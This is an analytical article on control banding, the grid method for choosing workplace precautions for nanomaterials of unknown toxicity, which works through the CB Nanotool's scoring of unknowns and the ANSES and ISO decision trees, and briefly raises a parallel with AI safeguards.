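# Control banding for materials of unknown toxicity, and whether the method transfers to AI

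## How precautions are chosen for a substance with no exposure limit

Control banding is a method of choosing workplace precautions by combining broad categories of hazard and exposure. Industrial hygienists, who protect workers from harmful dusts and vapours, use it mainly for substances that have no occupational exposure limit, which is the highest concentration in workplace air that an authority or expert body considers acceptable. Drug companies developed the approach in the 1980s and 1990s, and the British government adapted it for small businesses. Since 2007 researchers have extended it to engineered nanomaterials, which are deliberately made with structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). AI developers face a similar problem because they have to choose safeguards before testing has established what their systems can do.

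A typical case is a laboratory researcher who has to weigh a new powder that nobody has tested. According to *NanoSafe III*, which describes a banding tool for laboratories, safety data sheets rarely exist for new nanomaterials, and measuring exposure takes expensive equipment and expertise. The researcher still has to decide whether to weigh the powder on an open bench, in a fume hood or in a sealed box.

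*Nickel Nanoparticles* (Geraci, Schulte and Murashov, 2014) describes a 26-year-old chemist who weighed and handled nickel nanopowder on an open bench with no protective measures. She developed throat irritation, nasal congestion, facial flushing and skin reactions to her earrings and belt buckle, and a patch test then showed that she had become sensitive to nickel. According to Chemistry World's *Chemist's metal hypersensitivity after weighing powder on open bench underlines safety needs*, she had weighed the powder as if it were the bulk metal. Ordinary nickel also causes allergies, so the case does not establish that the nanoscale form was worse. Geraci, Schulte and Murashov, who worked at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), thought it prudent to assume that it was while the data were missing.

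### Measuring the air and comparing it with a limit

The usual method of industrial hygiene has three steps. A hygienist measures the concentration of a substance in the air that a worker breathes, compares the result with the exposure limit, and adds controls until the concentration falls below it. Paik, Zalk and Swuste (2008), in *Application of a pilot control banding tool for risk level assessment*, list four assumptions behind this method:

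1. The sample represents what the worker actually breathes.
2. Hygienists know the right index of exposure, that is, which property of the airborne particles to measure.
3. Instruments can measure that index.
4. Toxicologists know the exposure levels at which the particles cause harm.

Only the sampling assumption held for nanoparticles. Inertia and gravity hardly affect such small particles, so they follow the air into a sampling pump much as a gas would. The index of exposure was in dispute. Limits for dusts usually refer to mass per cubic metre, but several studies suggested that the total surface area of the particles predicted harm better, and others proposed counting particles. The choice matters because dividing one gram of spheres 1,000 nanometres across into spheres 10 nanometres across leaves the mass unchanged but increases the surface area a hundredfold and the number of particles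 a millionfold.

Without agreement on the index, nobody could say which instrument was right, and the available instruments registered larger particles as well as nanoparticles. Two that Paik and colleagues name responded to particles up to 1,000 nanometres across, ten times the usual upper bound for a nanoparticle, so ordinary dust could account for most of the reading.

Paik and colleagues thought the lack of toxicity data might be the largest barrier. The arithmetic behind a limit shows why. Naumann (2008), in *Control Banding in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, describes how drug companies calculate one:

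exposure limit = highest daily dose with no effect ÷ (safety factors × air breathed in a shift)

Suppose that 10 milligrams a day of a compound has no effect, the safety factors multiply to 100, and a worker breathes 10 cubic metres of air in a shift. The limit is then 10 micrograms per cubic metre. This calculation is impossible for an untested powder because its no-effect dose is unknown. The International Organization for Standardization still notes in the second edition of its guidance, *Nanotechnologies — Occupational risk management applied to engineered nanomaterials* (2026), that most existing limits apply to bulk materials and can be inappropriate for nanoscale ones.

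### Why the parent material is an unreliable guide

Borrowing the exposure limit of the parent material, the ordinary larger-scale form of the same substance, may be unreliable because particles of the same chemical can behave differently in the body once they are small enough. NIOSH's *General Safe Practices for Working with Engineered Nanomaterials in Research Laboratories* (2012) cites experiments on rodents and cell cultures in which nanoparticles were more toxic than the same mass of larger particles of similar composition.

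A particle's size affects how likely it is to settle in the respiratory tract. In a standard model of the human airways that Paik and colleagues cite, the chance is at least about 80% for particles of 1 to 10 nanometres, but can be as low as about 20% for particles of 41 to 100 nanometres. Some nanoparticles may also pass from the lungs into the blood and on to other organs.

Shape matters because long, thin particles can act like asbestos fibres. When researchers injected multi-walled carbon nanotubes (tiny hollow cylinders of carbon) into the abdominal cavities of mice, the tubes caused asbestos-like damage that the properties of bulk carbon would not have predicted. Injection bypasses the lungs, so the result is a warning about the shape but does not measure the risk from breathing the material.

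A material's toxicity depends on the chemistry of its surface as well as its surface area. Crystalline silica provokes a much stronger reaction in the lungs than an equal surface area of titanium dioxide does. Paik and colleagues attribute surface reactivity mainly to free radicals, highly reactive molecules that can damage tissue.

A nanomaterial is not necessarily more toxic than its parent material. NIOSH reports that nanoscale copper oxide was much more toxic than the micrometre-sized powder, but that the evidence does not support the same conclusion for metal oxides in general. The parent material's toxicity is therefore a starting point for estimating the nanomaterial's toxicity, and the size of the error is unknown.

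### Choosing a control from a grid

Control banding replaces the missing limit with two rough judgements. The user assigns the substance to a hazard band, based on how much harm it could do, and the task to an exposure band, based on how likely or how large the workers' contact with it is. A grid then combines the two to give the control band, which is the level of precaution. The approach works because, as ISO puts it, workers meet a great diversity of chemicals but there are only a few common ways of controlling them. A hygienist choosing among four levels of protection does not need a precise measure of a substance's toxicity.

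The best-known grid comes from COSHH Essentials, a scheme that Britain's Health and Safety Executive built around its Control of Substances Hazardous to Health regulations. *Control Banding* (Martinez and Eastlake, 2013) reproduces the version for powders, and the table below shows part of it. Materials like pellets have low dustiness, while fine powders like chalk dust, which hang in the air for minutes, have high dustiness.

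| Hazard group | Grams, low dustiness | Grams, high dustiness | Kilograms, high dustiness | Tonnes, high dustiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: skin or eye irritant, or not hazardous | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B: harmful on a single exposure | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C: severely irritating, corrosive or toxic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D: very toxic on a single exposure | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| E: risk of cancer or genetic damage | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

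The numbers stand for general ventilation (1), local exhaust ventilation or a similar engineering control (2), containment (3) and expert advice (4). A few grams of a dusty group C powder require local exhaust, and a few kilograms require containment.

General ventilation, the ordinary supply and removal of air in a room, dilutes a contaminant after it has escaped. NIOSH gives a recommended range of 4 to 12 air changes an hour for laboratories. If the air mixes perfectly, 4 changes an hour leave about 14% of a release in the room after half an hour, and 12 leave about 0.2%. Real rooms mix less well, and a person leaning over a balance breathes the dust before it has spread. NIOSH considers general ventilation alone inappropriate for engineered nanomaterials or any other new, uncharacterized chemical.

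Local exhaust ventilation captures the contaminant at its source. In laboratories this is usually done with a fume hood, a cabinet with a sliding front window and a fan that pulls room air in past the worker and out through a duct. The air should enter at roughly 0.4 to 0.6 metres per second. Turbulence at the open front can stir up a fine powder or carry it back towards the worker. When researchers handled aluminium oxide nanopowder in three designs of hood, the oldest and simplest design released the most powder into the worker's breathing zone.

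Containment means keeping the material inside a closed system, such as a glove box. This is a sealed chamber with gloves fixed into its wall, so the worker can handle the powder without breathing the air around it.

Naumann, a toxicologist at the drug company Merck, asked 16 pharmaceutical companies what dust concentrations they expected with each type of equipment. Their answers were above 100 or above 10,000 micrograms per cubic metre for general ventilation, about 100 to 5,000 for simple movable exhaust ducts, and 0.01 to 10 for glove boxes and similar isolators. Naumann attributes the large spread within each type to differences in design and operators' technique. But the gap between general ventilation and isolators is wide enough that a rough category can be useful.

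### From drug factories to nanomaterials

Chemical companies used similar grids in the 1970s to rank possible explosions and toxic releases by likelihood and severity (Zalk and Nelson, 2006, *History and Evolution of Control Banding*). In the late 1980s drug makers applied the idea to everyday exposure, because their new compounds were growing more potent and staff had to handle them long before the toxicity studies were complete.

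By then, Merck had spent about ten years setting numerical limits for its drugs and finding out which equipment could meet them. That experience let the company choose precautions for a new compound without first setting a limit. Its toxicologists assigned the compound to a category based on its potency, the severity of its effects and whether those effects were reversible. Each category specified equipment that had worked for similar compounds. The categories drew on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes, for which there may be no safe dose.

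According to Zalk and Nelson, these early schemes chose controls directly from toxicity, while COSHH Essentials, which the Health and Safety Executive set out in a series of papers in 1998, made likely exposure a separate input. (Naumann says Merck's tables also accounted for exposure, through the type of operation.) COSHH Essentials was meant for small firms with no hygienist on staff. A manager could get the hazard group from the standard risk phrases on a chemical's label, and otherwise needed to know only the quantity and how dusty or volatile the chemical was. In later studies, researchers disputed how well the resulting controls protect workers.

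Andrew Maynard, then chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies in Washington, proposed a version of control banding for nanomaterials in a 2007 article. He kept the four control approaches of COSHH Essentials. An "impact index" would combine the hazard of the bulk substance with the size, shape, surface area and surface activity of the particles. An "exposure index" would combine the amount in use with its dustiness. *Nanotechnology*, the project's news release about the article, presents the proposal as a course between inaction and banning all nanomaterials as hazardous. Maynard called the proposal "still very much at the conceptual stage".

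Some institutions prefer a single rule to graded precautions. Iowa State University tells its laboratories to treat all nanomaterials as hazardous and to weigh them in a glove box, biosafety cabinet or fume hood. This rule is easy to follow and needs no data, but it doesn't help laboratories choose between the hood and the glove box, or decide which of several projects should get money for better equipment.

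### Where an unknown enters the grid

Control banding sets precautions using two axes, hazard and exposure. Uncertainty has no axis of its own, so whoever fills in the form must first turn "nobody knows" into a score or a band. The grid then works exactly as it would for a well-studied substance. An untested powder that someone has placed in group C gets the same precautions as a powder with proven group C toxicity, and a reader cannot tell from the final number whether the toxicity was proven or assumed.

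The conversion can determine which precautions are recommended. Group A in COSHH Essentials also includes every substance whose label has none of the risk phrases for groups B to E. This is reasonable for chemicals that have been tested and classified, the only ones the scheme is meant for. Applied to a new powder with a blank label, the same rule would treat missing data as evidence of safety, and for a few grams it would recommend general ventilation. Martinez and Eastlake give an example in which two employees clean about a kilogram of dry silver nanopowder out of a reactor. The safety data sheet listed no risk phrases, so Martinez and Eastlake estimated the hazard from the sheet's written warnings and arrived at containment. Group A would have led to local exhaust at most.

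Drug makers had already faced this problem. Naumann calls assigning compounds to a category with little or no information one of the industry's biggest challenges. Merck put such compounds in its category 3 by default, which corresponds to 10 to 100 micrograms per cubic metre and rules out scooping dry powder in the open, even under local exhaust. Martinez and Eastlake describe a stricter practice in the same industry, where a new compound is presumed highly potent and the target is 1 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre. Merck could defend its choice with an analysis of large databases of well-studied chemicals, which indicated that 10 micrograms per cubic metre protects adequately when nothing suggests unusual toxicity. The developers of the first nanomaterial tools had very few toxicity studies to draw on.

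Paik and colleagues found that deciding how to set the scores was the biggest challenge in building a tool, and ISO acknowledges that the method requires assumptions about information that is "desirable but unavailable". The CB Nanotool, which Paik and colleagues introduced in 2008, gives an unknown property three quarters of the worst possible score, while ISO's specification and several similar tools move the material to a higher hazard band. The tools use roughly the same grid but differ in how they treat unknown properties.

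## The CB Nanotool: an unknown counts as three quarters of the worst case

Samuel Paik and David Zalk, industrial hygienists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, built the CB Nanotool with Paul Swuste of Delft University of Technology for small-scale research with nanomaterials. The user answers questions about the material and the task in a spreadsheet, which calculates a severity score for the hazard and a probability score for the exposure, each out of 100. Each score falls into one of four bands, and a grid combines the two bands. An answer of "unknown" gets 75% of the points for the worst answer to that question.

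Paik and colleagues published the pilot version of the Nanotool in 2008. Zalk, Paik and Swuste revised its points to make version 2.0 in *Evaluating the Control Banding Nanotool* (2009). Researchers were still using that version more than a decade later, for example in *Occupational Exposure to Incidental Nanomaterials in Metal Additive Manufacturing*, a study of metal 3D printing.

### The factors and their points

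Severity in version 2.0 depends on 15 factors. Nine describe the nanomaterial and carry 70 points, and six describe the parent material and carry 30.

| Severity factor | Points | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Surface reactivity | High 10, medium 5, low 0 | 7.5 |
| Particle shape | Tube or fibre 10, irregular 5, compact or spherical 0 | 7.5 |
| Particle diameter | 1–10 nm 10, 11–40 nm 5, 41–100 nm 0 | 7.5 |
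| Solubility | Insoluble 10, soluble 5 | 7.5 |
| Nanomaterial causes cancer, reproductive harm, mutations, skin hazards or asthma (five factors) | Yes 6, no 0 for each | 4.5 each |
| Exposure limit of the parent material, in micrograms per cubic metre | Below 10: 10; 10–100: 5; 101–1,000: 2.5; above 1,000: 0 | 7.5 |
| Parent material causes cancer, reproductive harm, mutations, skin hazards or asthma (five factors) | Yes 4, no 0 for each | 3 each |

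A group at Livermore, including the laboratory's medical director and the head of its nanoscale synthesis laboratory, worked on the weights in more than 20 meetings over six months. Researchers agreed that size, shape, surface chemistry and solubility all affect toxicity, but published studies had not established which matters most, so the group gave each 10 points. It also weighted the nanomaterial's health effects equally, because any one of them would lead toxicologists to lower an exposure limit.

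Some experts objected that 10 points were too few for the parent material's exposure limit, which is often the best-researched fact on the form. Zalk and colleagues replied that the health effects that lead to a strict limit, such as cancer, are scored separately, so a dangerous parent material can contribute up to 30 points. But the form scores only five such effects, so a parent material with a strict limit because it damages the kidneys would still get only the 10 points.

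The pilot version had 13 severity factors. Version 2.0 added asthma as a factor for both the nanomaterial and the parent material, and cut the points for the other health effects from 7.5 to 6 or from 5 to 4 to keep the total at 100. It also widened the scale for exposure limits. Zalk and colleagues did not expect these changes to affect the risk levels much.

The probability score has five factors.

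| Probability factor | Points | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of nanomaterial in the task | Over 100 mg 25, 11–100 mg 12.5, up to 10 mg 6.25 | 18.75 |
| Dustiness or mistiness | High 30, medium 15, low 7.5, none 0 | 22.5 |
| Workers with similar exposure | Over 15: 15; 11–15: 10; 6–10: 5; 1–5: 0 | 11.25 |
| Frequency | Daily 15, weekly 10, monthly 5, less often 0 | 11.25 |
| Duration | Over 4 hours 15, 1–4 hours 10, 30–60 minutes 5, under 30 minutes 0 | 11.25 |

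Dustiness and amount account for 55 of the 100 points because Maynard's earlier proposal used only those two factors. A dustiness rating of "none" overrides the other four factors and puts the task in the lowest probability band. Unstirred liquid suspensions and nanotubes fixed to a solid surface, for example, get this rating. The number of workers accounts for 15 points because Livermore has many researchers handling nanomaterials, and Zalk and colleagues suggest that a small laboratory might move those points to other factors.

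The scale for amounts fits research work too. Anything over a tenth of a gram gets the full 25 points, so a gram and a tonne score the same. Paik and colleagues warned that large-scale manufacturing would need different ranges.

The grid has severity down the side and probability across the top:

| Severity | Probability 0–25: extremely unlikely | 26–50: less likely | 51–75: likely | 76–100: probable |
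|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25: low | RL1 | RL1 | RL1 | RL2 |
| 26–50: medium | RL1 | RL1 | RL2 | RL3 |
| 51–75: high | RL2 | RL2 | RL3 | RL4 |
| 76–100: very high | RL3 | RL3 | RL4 | RL4 |

RL1 means general ventilation, RL2 a fume hood or other local exhaust ventilation, RL3 containment and RL4 specialist advice. Zalk, Chase and Paik (2018), in *Working With Engineered Nanomaterials*, explain that the tool has four levels because users choose the middle level too often when there are three, as in a traffic light, and because a five-by-five matrix is too complex for what is known about nanomaterials.

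### Why three quarters

Paik and colleagues expected many of the answers about severity to be "unknown". They acknowledged that treating each unknown as a high hazard would be the most cautious approach, but thought it too cautious and likely to burden the people managing the work unnecessarily. Zalk and Paik (2009) argue in *Control Banding and Nanotechnology* that this approach would almost always lead to the highest level of control. They wanted to protect workers without stifling research.

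Most of the experts the developers consulted accepted that 75% erred on the safe side. One reported that Dutch companies most commonly took a stricter approach and accepted no exposure while the hazards were uncertain.

The developers say they chose 75% so that an operation about which nothing is known gets RL3, containment, and moves to RL4 if a single factor then turns out to be high.

In version 2.0, only percentages from about 74% to 75% give both of these results whichever severity factor turns out to be adverse. Suppose an unknown scores a fraction *f* of the maximum points. A wholly unknown material then scores 100*f*, which stays within the high band only if *f* is at most 0.75. If one of the 4-point factors turns out to be adverse, the score becomes 100*f* + 4(1 − *f*), which exceeds 75 only if *f* is above about 0.74.

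So the percentage depends on where the designers drew the line between the high and very high bands. If they had drawn it at 80, the same reasoning would have led to about 80%. The reasoning doesn't use an estimate of how often an untested nanomaterial is toxic.

### The metal-foam example

Paik and colleagues tried the pilot version on five operations, one of which made metal foams. Researchers weighed nickel, copper and silver nanopowders in a glove box and mixed them with water and tiny polystyrene spheres. They removed the water and heated the mixture in a furnace until the polystyrene vaporized, which left metal full of very small holes.

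The severity score came from these entries:

| Entry | Points in the pilot version |
|---|---|
| Surface reactivity unknown | 7.5 |
| Particles compact or spherical | 0 |
| Diameter 1–10 nm | 10 |
| Insoluble | 10 |
| Cancer, reproductive harm, mutations and skin hazards from the nanomaterial all unknown | 4 × 5.625 = 22.5 |
| Parent material's exposure limit 10 micrograms per cubic metre | 5 |
| Parent material causes cancer | 5 |
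| Parent material is a skin hazard | 5 |
| Parent material does not cause reproductive harm or mutations | 0 |
| **Total** | **65** |

The total of 65 depends on how the tool scores an exposure limit of exactly 10 micrograms. The scale printed in the 2008 article gives 10 points for limits from 0 to 10, which would make the total 70. The 2009 article restates the pilot scale with 5 points for limits from 2 to 10, which matches the published 65. Version 2.0 also gives 5 points for a limit of exactly 10.

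The researchers handled up to 400 milligrams of very dusty powder a day. They worked with it weekly, for one to four hours, in a group of no more than five. The probability score was therefore 75: 25 for the amount, 30 for dustiness, 0 for the number of workers, 10 for frequency and 10 for duration. High severity and a "likely" probability give RL3, and the glove box already met that requirement.

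Unknown properties supplied 30 of the 65 severity points. If they had scored zero, the severity would have been 35, which is in the medium band, and the recommended precaution would have been a fume hood (RL2) instead of containment.

The exact percentage hardly mattered. The unknown factors had a combined maximum of 40 points, so the severity score is 35 + 40*f*. It reaches 51, the bottom of the high band, at 40%, and it is still only 75 at 100%. Any value from 40% to 100% gives RL3. (With 10 points for the exposure limit, as in the scale printed in 2008, full points for every unknown would give a score of 80 and RL4.)

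### How much the percentage matters in other operations

The same calculation gives less reassuring results for the other four operations. The table uses the answers that Paik and colleagues published and the pilot points that reproduce their totals. Each cell shows the severity score and the resulting risk level.

| Operation | Unknowns score 0% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal foam | 35, RL2 | 55, RL3 | 65, RL3 | 75, RL3 |
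| Making ceramic nanoparticles in a flame | 0, RL1 | 30, RL2 | 45, RL2 | 60, RL3 |
| Growing carbon nanotubes on a surface | 30, RL1 | 50, RL1 | 60, RL2 | 70, RL2 |
| Milling and pressing ceramic nanoparticles | 20, RL1 | 45, RL2 | 57.5, RL3 | 70, RL3 |
| Drying uranium dioxide | 25, RL1 | 52.5, RL3 | 66.25, RL3 | 80, RL4 |

Ignoring the unknowns would have lowered the risk level of all five operations. Reducing the percentage from 75% to 50% would have lowered two of the levels, and increasing it to 100% would have raised two. The percentage therefore matters in practice, though it makes little difference to the metal foam.

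The result for flame synthesis depends most heavily on the rule. The known facts about the ceramic particles added no points, so all 45 came from unknowns. The result was a fume hood, but it would have been containment if unknowns had received full points.

Milling and pressing was the only operation where the tool recommended better equipment than the laboratory was using. That result also depended on counting unknowns as 75% of the worst case. At 60%, the severity score would have been 50, and the existing fume hood would have been enough.

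The table also weakens the argument that scoring unknowns as high would almost always lead to the highest level of control. With full points for every unknown, only the uranium dioxide operation reaches RL4. The totals stayed lower for the others because the researchers knew the size, shape or solubility of most of these materials and had good information about the tasks. The argument holds for an operation about which nothing is known, which would score 100 on both axes, but the researchers had some information about all five.

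### What a test result does to the score

Zalk, Chase and Paik claim that the rule also gives users an incentive to replace unknowns with facts, because more information tends to lower the scores. A user who learns more can repeat the assessment and may be able to justify less expensive precautions.

An unknown scores 75% of the maximum, so answering a yes-or-no question lowers the expected score whenever the chance of a "yes" is below 75%. Suppose a nanomaterial has a one-in-five chance of being carcinogenic. The carcinogenicity entry scores 4.5 points while the answer is unknown, and testing lowers its expected score to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points.

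But precautions change only when the score crosses a boundary between bands, and a wholly unknown material starts at the top of the high band, with a version 2.0 score of 75. If the cancer test is positive, the score rises to 76.5, and with a "likely" probability the operation moves from containment to specialist advice. If the test is negative, the score falls to 70.5 and containment is still required. The test can therefore raise the cost of the precautions but not lower it, so a manager who cares only about that cost has no reason to run it.

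The same is true of every other severity factor. Even the smallest adverse finding, such as a skin hazard in the parent material, adds one point and moves the material into the very high band. The score has to fall by about 25 points to reach the medium band, and no single benign finding lowers it by more than 7.5, so at least four benign findings are needed.

| What the user learns about a wholly unknown material | New severity score | Band |
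|---|---|---|
| The parent material is a skin hazard | 76 | Very high |
| The nanomaterial is insoluble | 77.5 | Very high |
| The nanomaterial causes none of the five health effects | 52.5 | High |
| The parent material causes none of them and has an exposure limit above 1,000 micrograms | 52.5 | High |
| The particles are compact, larger than 40 nm and have low surface reactivity | 52.5 | High |
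| The same facts about the particles, plus a parent exposure limit above 1,000 micrograms | 45 | Medium |

A laboratory could thus obtain clean results for cancer, reproductive harm, mutations, skin hazards and asthma without being allowed to relax any precaution. Solubility is one of the easier properties to establish, but many nanomaterials are insoluble, and entering that as the first fact may well raise the severity band. Dunn, Eastlake and colleagues entered all six of the materials they assessed in *Control Banding Tools for Engineered Nanoparticles* as insoluble.

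The quickest way to lower the score requires no toxicity tests on the nanomaterial. Suppose a user finds that an insoluble powder is made of compact particles larger than 40 nanometres, and published lists show that the parent material has an exposure limit above 1,000 micrograms and causes neither cancer nor mutations. The severity score falls from 75 to 49, in the medium band, while every question about the toxicity of the nanomaterial itself remains unanswered. Half of the reduction for benign findings comes from the powder's own size and shape, and much of the rest comes from the parent material, which can be an unreliable guide.

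The incentive to test works better when the score starts lower in its band, because bad results are then less likely to require stricter precautions. The metal foam scored 65 under the pilot points. If all five of its unknowns had turned out as badly as possible, the score would have risen only to 75 and the precautions would have stayed the same. Three benign health results would have lowered the score to about 48 and allowed a fume hood.

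Because of earlier research on nanoscale silica, the tool required less strict controls for it. Dunn and colleagues at NIOSH assumed that a few workers handled 50 grams of dry powder a day. They entered "no" for cancer, reproductive harm, mutations and skin hazards from nanoscale silica. It was the only one of their six materials in the medium severity band, and the tool gave RL2. Four "unknown" answers would have added 18 points, enough to put silica in the high band and require containment.

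So the developers' claim holds for materials users already know something about, but largely fails for the least-known ones. Giving unknowns full points would remove the penalty for testing, because no result could raise the score. Giving them zero would increase the penalty, because results could only add points.

### Exposure is the cheaper axis

Facts about exposure are usually much easier to get than facts about toxicity. A supervisor knows how much powder a task uses, how many people do it, how often and for how long. Even measuring a nanomaterial's surface reactivity, however, may require an animal study in which researchers analyse lung fluid from exposed rats for signs of inflammation and tissue damage.

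An operation with no information on either axis has a probability score of 75. Learning that no more than five people do the work takes off 11.25 points, and learning that it produces little dust takes off another 15. The score is then 48.75, and the requirement falls from containment to a fume hood, even though nothing more is known about whether the powder is toxic.

Zalk and colleagues recommend this route because users cannot control the pace of toxicology but can address the probability factors immediately. For the metal foam, reducing the amount from 400 to 100 milligrams and the dustiness from high to medium would lower the probability score from 75 to 47.5, which would allow a fume hood with no new toxicity data. Unlike a toxicity test, these changes also reduce the amount of powder that can reach workers.

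One case involved grinding and shaping a nanomaterial product. The tool recommended a control that was too expensive for the facility, and an employee began looking for probability factors to change. The team could have used less material or done the work less often. The hygienist suggested measuring the dust instead, and a particle counter detected no more particles during the work than in the background air. The team kept its existing controls.

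This was a sensible use of a measurement because it answered the question worth the most points on the probability axis. But the counter registered only particles from 20 to 1,000 nanometres across, so it could not detect those of 1 to 10 nanometres, which get the most severity points for size.

The required control also depends on exposure, so an unknown material gets containment only if the task is unknown too or has a probability score between 51 and 75. For example, a task in which up to five workers handle 10 milligrams of a low-dust powder for two hours once a week has a probability score of 6.25 + 7.5 + 0 + 10 + 10 = 33.75. If the material is wholly unknown, its severity is high, and the result is RL2, a fume hood.

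That outcome depends on scoring unknowns at 75%. At 76%, the material would be in the very high band and the same small task would require containment. A fume hood may be reasonable for 10 milligrams of powder that raises little dust, and a wholly unknown material never gets less than that, because the high band has no RL1. But the precaution relies on the user's estimate that dustiness is low, and Paik and colleagues caution that nanoparticles may be too small for users to judge dustiness by eye.

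If a few facts about a nanomaterial are favourable, the tool can recommend less than a fume hood even when the material's toxicity is unknown. One example is an insoluble powder of compact particles larger than 40 nanometres, with a parent material that has a lenient exposure limit and none of the five health effects. Nobody has tested the nanomaterial's surface reactivity or any of its health effects. Its severity score is 10 for insolubility, 7.5 for surface reactivity and 22.5 for the health effects, a total of 40. For the small task above, the tool then recommends RL1, general ventilation, which NIOSH considers inappropriate for engineered nanomaterials when used alone.

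### A confirmed carcinogen can score less than an unknown powder

Adding up points also lets a low score on one property offset a high score on another. Suppose researchers have thoroughly studied an insoluble nanomaterial and confirmed that both it and its parent material cause cancer. But the particles are compact, larger than 40 nanometres and not very reactive, and neither material causes any of the other health effects.

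Version 2.0 gives this material 10 points because it is insoluble, 6 because it causes cancer and 4 because its parent material also causes cancer. The total of 20 falls in the low severity band. If the parent material has an exposure limit below 10 micrograms, the score is 30, which falls in the medium band. A wholly unknown material scores 75.

With the metal foam's probability score of 75, the confirmed carcinogen would get general ventilation at a severity score of 20 and a fume hood at 30, while the unknown powder would get containment. COSHH Essentials, by contrast, refers users to an expert for any quantity of a substance in its cancer group.

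In an even more extreme case, a material could cause all five health effects in both its nanoscale and parent forms, be insoluble and have the strictest category of exposure limit. If its particles were compact, larger than 40 nanometres and not very reactive, it would score 70, still less than the unknown material. Such a material may never exist, since one that does so much damage is unlikely to have an unreactive surface, but the example shows how much weight the tool gives to unanswered questions compared with confirmed harm.

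Titanium dioxide is a real material with some of the same features. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies it as possibly carcinogenic to humans. Dunn and colleagues found that this classification alone put the material in the highest hazard band of several other tools, including ISO's. The CB Nanotool put it in the high severity band, one below the top, and required containment.

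The unknown answers about its surface, shape, size and other health effects added more than 30 points to its score, while the two "yes" answers on cancer added 10. Benign answers to the unknown questions would have lowered the severity band, even with the same evidence on cancer. Dunn and colleagues found it difficult to say whether the stricter tools made the better choice, because the hazard data were so incomplete. The additive score does have the advantage of distinguishing between materials. It spread the six materials across RL2, RL3 and RL4, whereas ISO's method gave all six the maximum level of control.

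Paik and colleagues, who developed the tool, respond to anomalies of this kind by saying that "some level of expert judgment should be used" to make sure the recommended controls suit the activity. They describe the weights and ranges as educated guesses, and expected to change them as research progressed. In *A Quantitative Validation of the Control Banding Nanotool* and earlier trials, the developers compared the tool's recommendations with air measurements and hygienists' choices.

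Expert reviewers would probably catch the carcinogen that scores 20. Livermore, where the tool is now mandatory, included expert review from the start. A field hygienist and the laboratory's nanotechnology safety specialist visited the workplace together, interviewed the workers and agreed on the answers before entering them.

The safeguard is weaker for other users. Zalk, Chase and Paik describe control banding as designed for people who are not experts, and a small company may have no hygienist to question the result. The matrix calls for a specialist only at RL4, and the confirmed carcinogen comes out at RL1 in most tasks, so the result would not prompt a user to ask for help. A separate rule requiring specialist review for any confirmed carcinogen would fix this without changing the 75% score for unknowns, because the problem comes from adding the points together.

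## ISO/TS 12901-2 and similar tools: an unknown moves to a higher hazard band

Other tools replace the CB Nanotool's points with a decision tree. The user answers a few questions about the material, and an unfavourable or missing answer moves it to a higher hazard band. A favourable answer never moves it down, so compact particles cannot give a carcinogen a low hazard rating.

ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and occupational health and safety, published one of the first such trees in 2010. ISO's control banding specification, ISO/TS 12901-2, followed in 2014. Dunn and colleagues describe its method as similar.

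### The ANSES decision tree

The experts who built the ANSES tool meant it for occupational health specialists who know little about the toxicology of nanomaterials. The user works through these steps:

1. Check whether the product contains a nanomaterial. If it does not, ordinary control banding applies.
2. Check whether an authority has already classified the nanomaterial. If so, use that classification as it stands.
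3. Check whether the material consists of long fibres that persist in the lungs. If so, it goes into hazard band 5, the highest, and a toxicologist has to assess it.
4. Otherwise, start from the hazard band of the parent material, which follows from its official classification and the groups in COSHH Essentials.
5. If there is no parent material, start from an analogous material and add one band. An analogous material belongs to the same chemical category and has a similar composition or crystal structure and similar documented properties.
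6. If there is neither a parent nor an analogue, use band 5 until more information is available.
7. Add one band unless the nanomaterial dissolves completely within an hour, in water or in simulated lung fluid.
8. Add one band unless evidence shows that the nanomaterial is no more reactive than its parent or analogue.

For a material that reaches the last two steps, the rule amounts to a short sum:

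hazard band = starting band + 1 for an analogue + 1 for slow or unknown dissolution + 1 for higher or unknown reactivity, up to a maximum of 5

Suppose the parent material is in band 2 (slight hazard). The nanomaterial does not dissolve within an hour, so it moves to band 3. Nobody has measured its reactivity, so it moves to band 4, alongside materials known to be highly toxic. If the user had found no parent material and started from an analogue in band 2, the same answers would have led to band 5.

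The extra band for using an analogue is purely an allowance for uncertainty, since the data come from a different substance, while the one for poor solubility reflects a real property of the material. Toxicologists can treat a particle that dissolves quickly like any other dissolved chemical, but one that stays intact can build up in the lungs or travel to other organs. The experts chose one hour as the cutoff because some studies had found insoluble nanoparticles entering the cells that line the lungs, and deeper tissue, within that time. They acknowledged that there was almost no evidence on where to draw the line between safe and hazardous solubility.

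The experts expected nanoparticles to be more reactive because of their larger surface area, and asked users to show otherwise. A material of unknown reactivity therefore gets the same band as one that has proved more reactive. The CB Nanotool would give the unknown material three quarters of the available points.

Missing answers are likely to be common. Liguori, Hansen and colleagues (2016), in *Control banding tools for occupational exposure assessment of nanomaterials*, note that standard technical and safety data sheets lack the kind of solubility data that the ANSES tool requires. *A comparison of control banding tools for nanomaterials* (2016) found that the data sheets do not always provide what some tools need to estimate the hazard, and that filling the gap takes expert judgement.

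### What a test can change

The table applies the sum to every starting band.

| Starting band | Dissolves quickly, no more reactive | Insoluble, no more reactive | Insoluble, reactivity unknown | Insoluble, reactivity unknown, starting from an analogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A manager who wants cheaper precautions can order a reactivity test without risking a higher hazard band, because the tree already treats an untested material as if the result were bad. A good result can lower the band by one. Under the CB Nanotool, by contrast, one bad result can move a wholly unknown material into a higher band.

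The benefit disappears near the top of the scale. An insoluble nanomaterial stays in band 5 whatever the reactivity test shows if its parent is in band 4 or its analogue is in band 3. The laboratory would have to wait for an official classification or ask a nanotoxicology specialist to override the band. The experts allowed an override only on such a specialist's assessment or on unequivocal scientific data.

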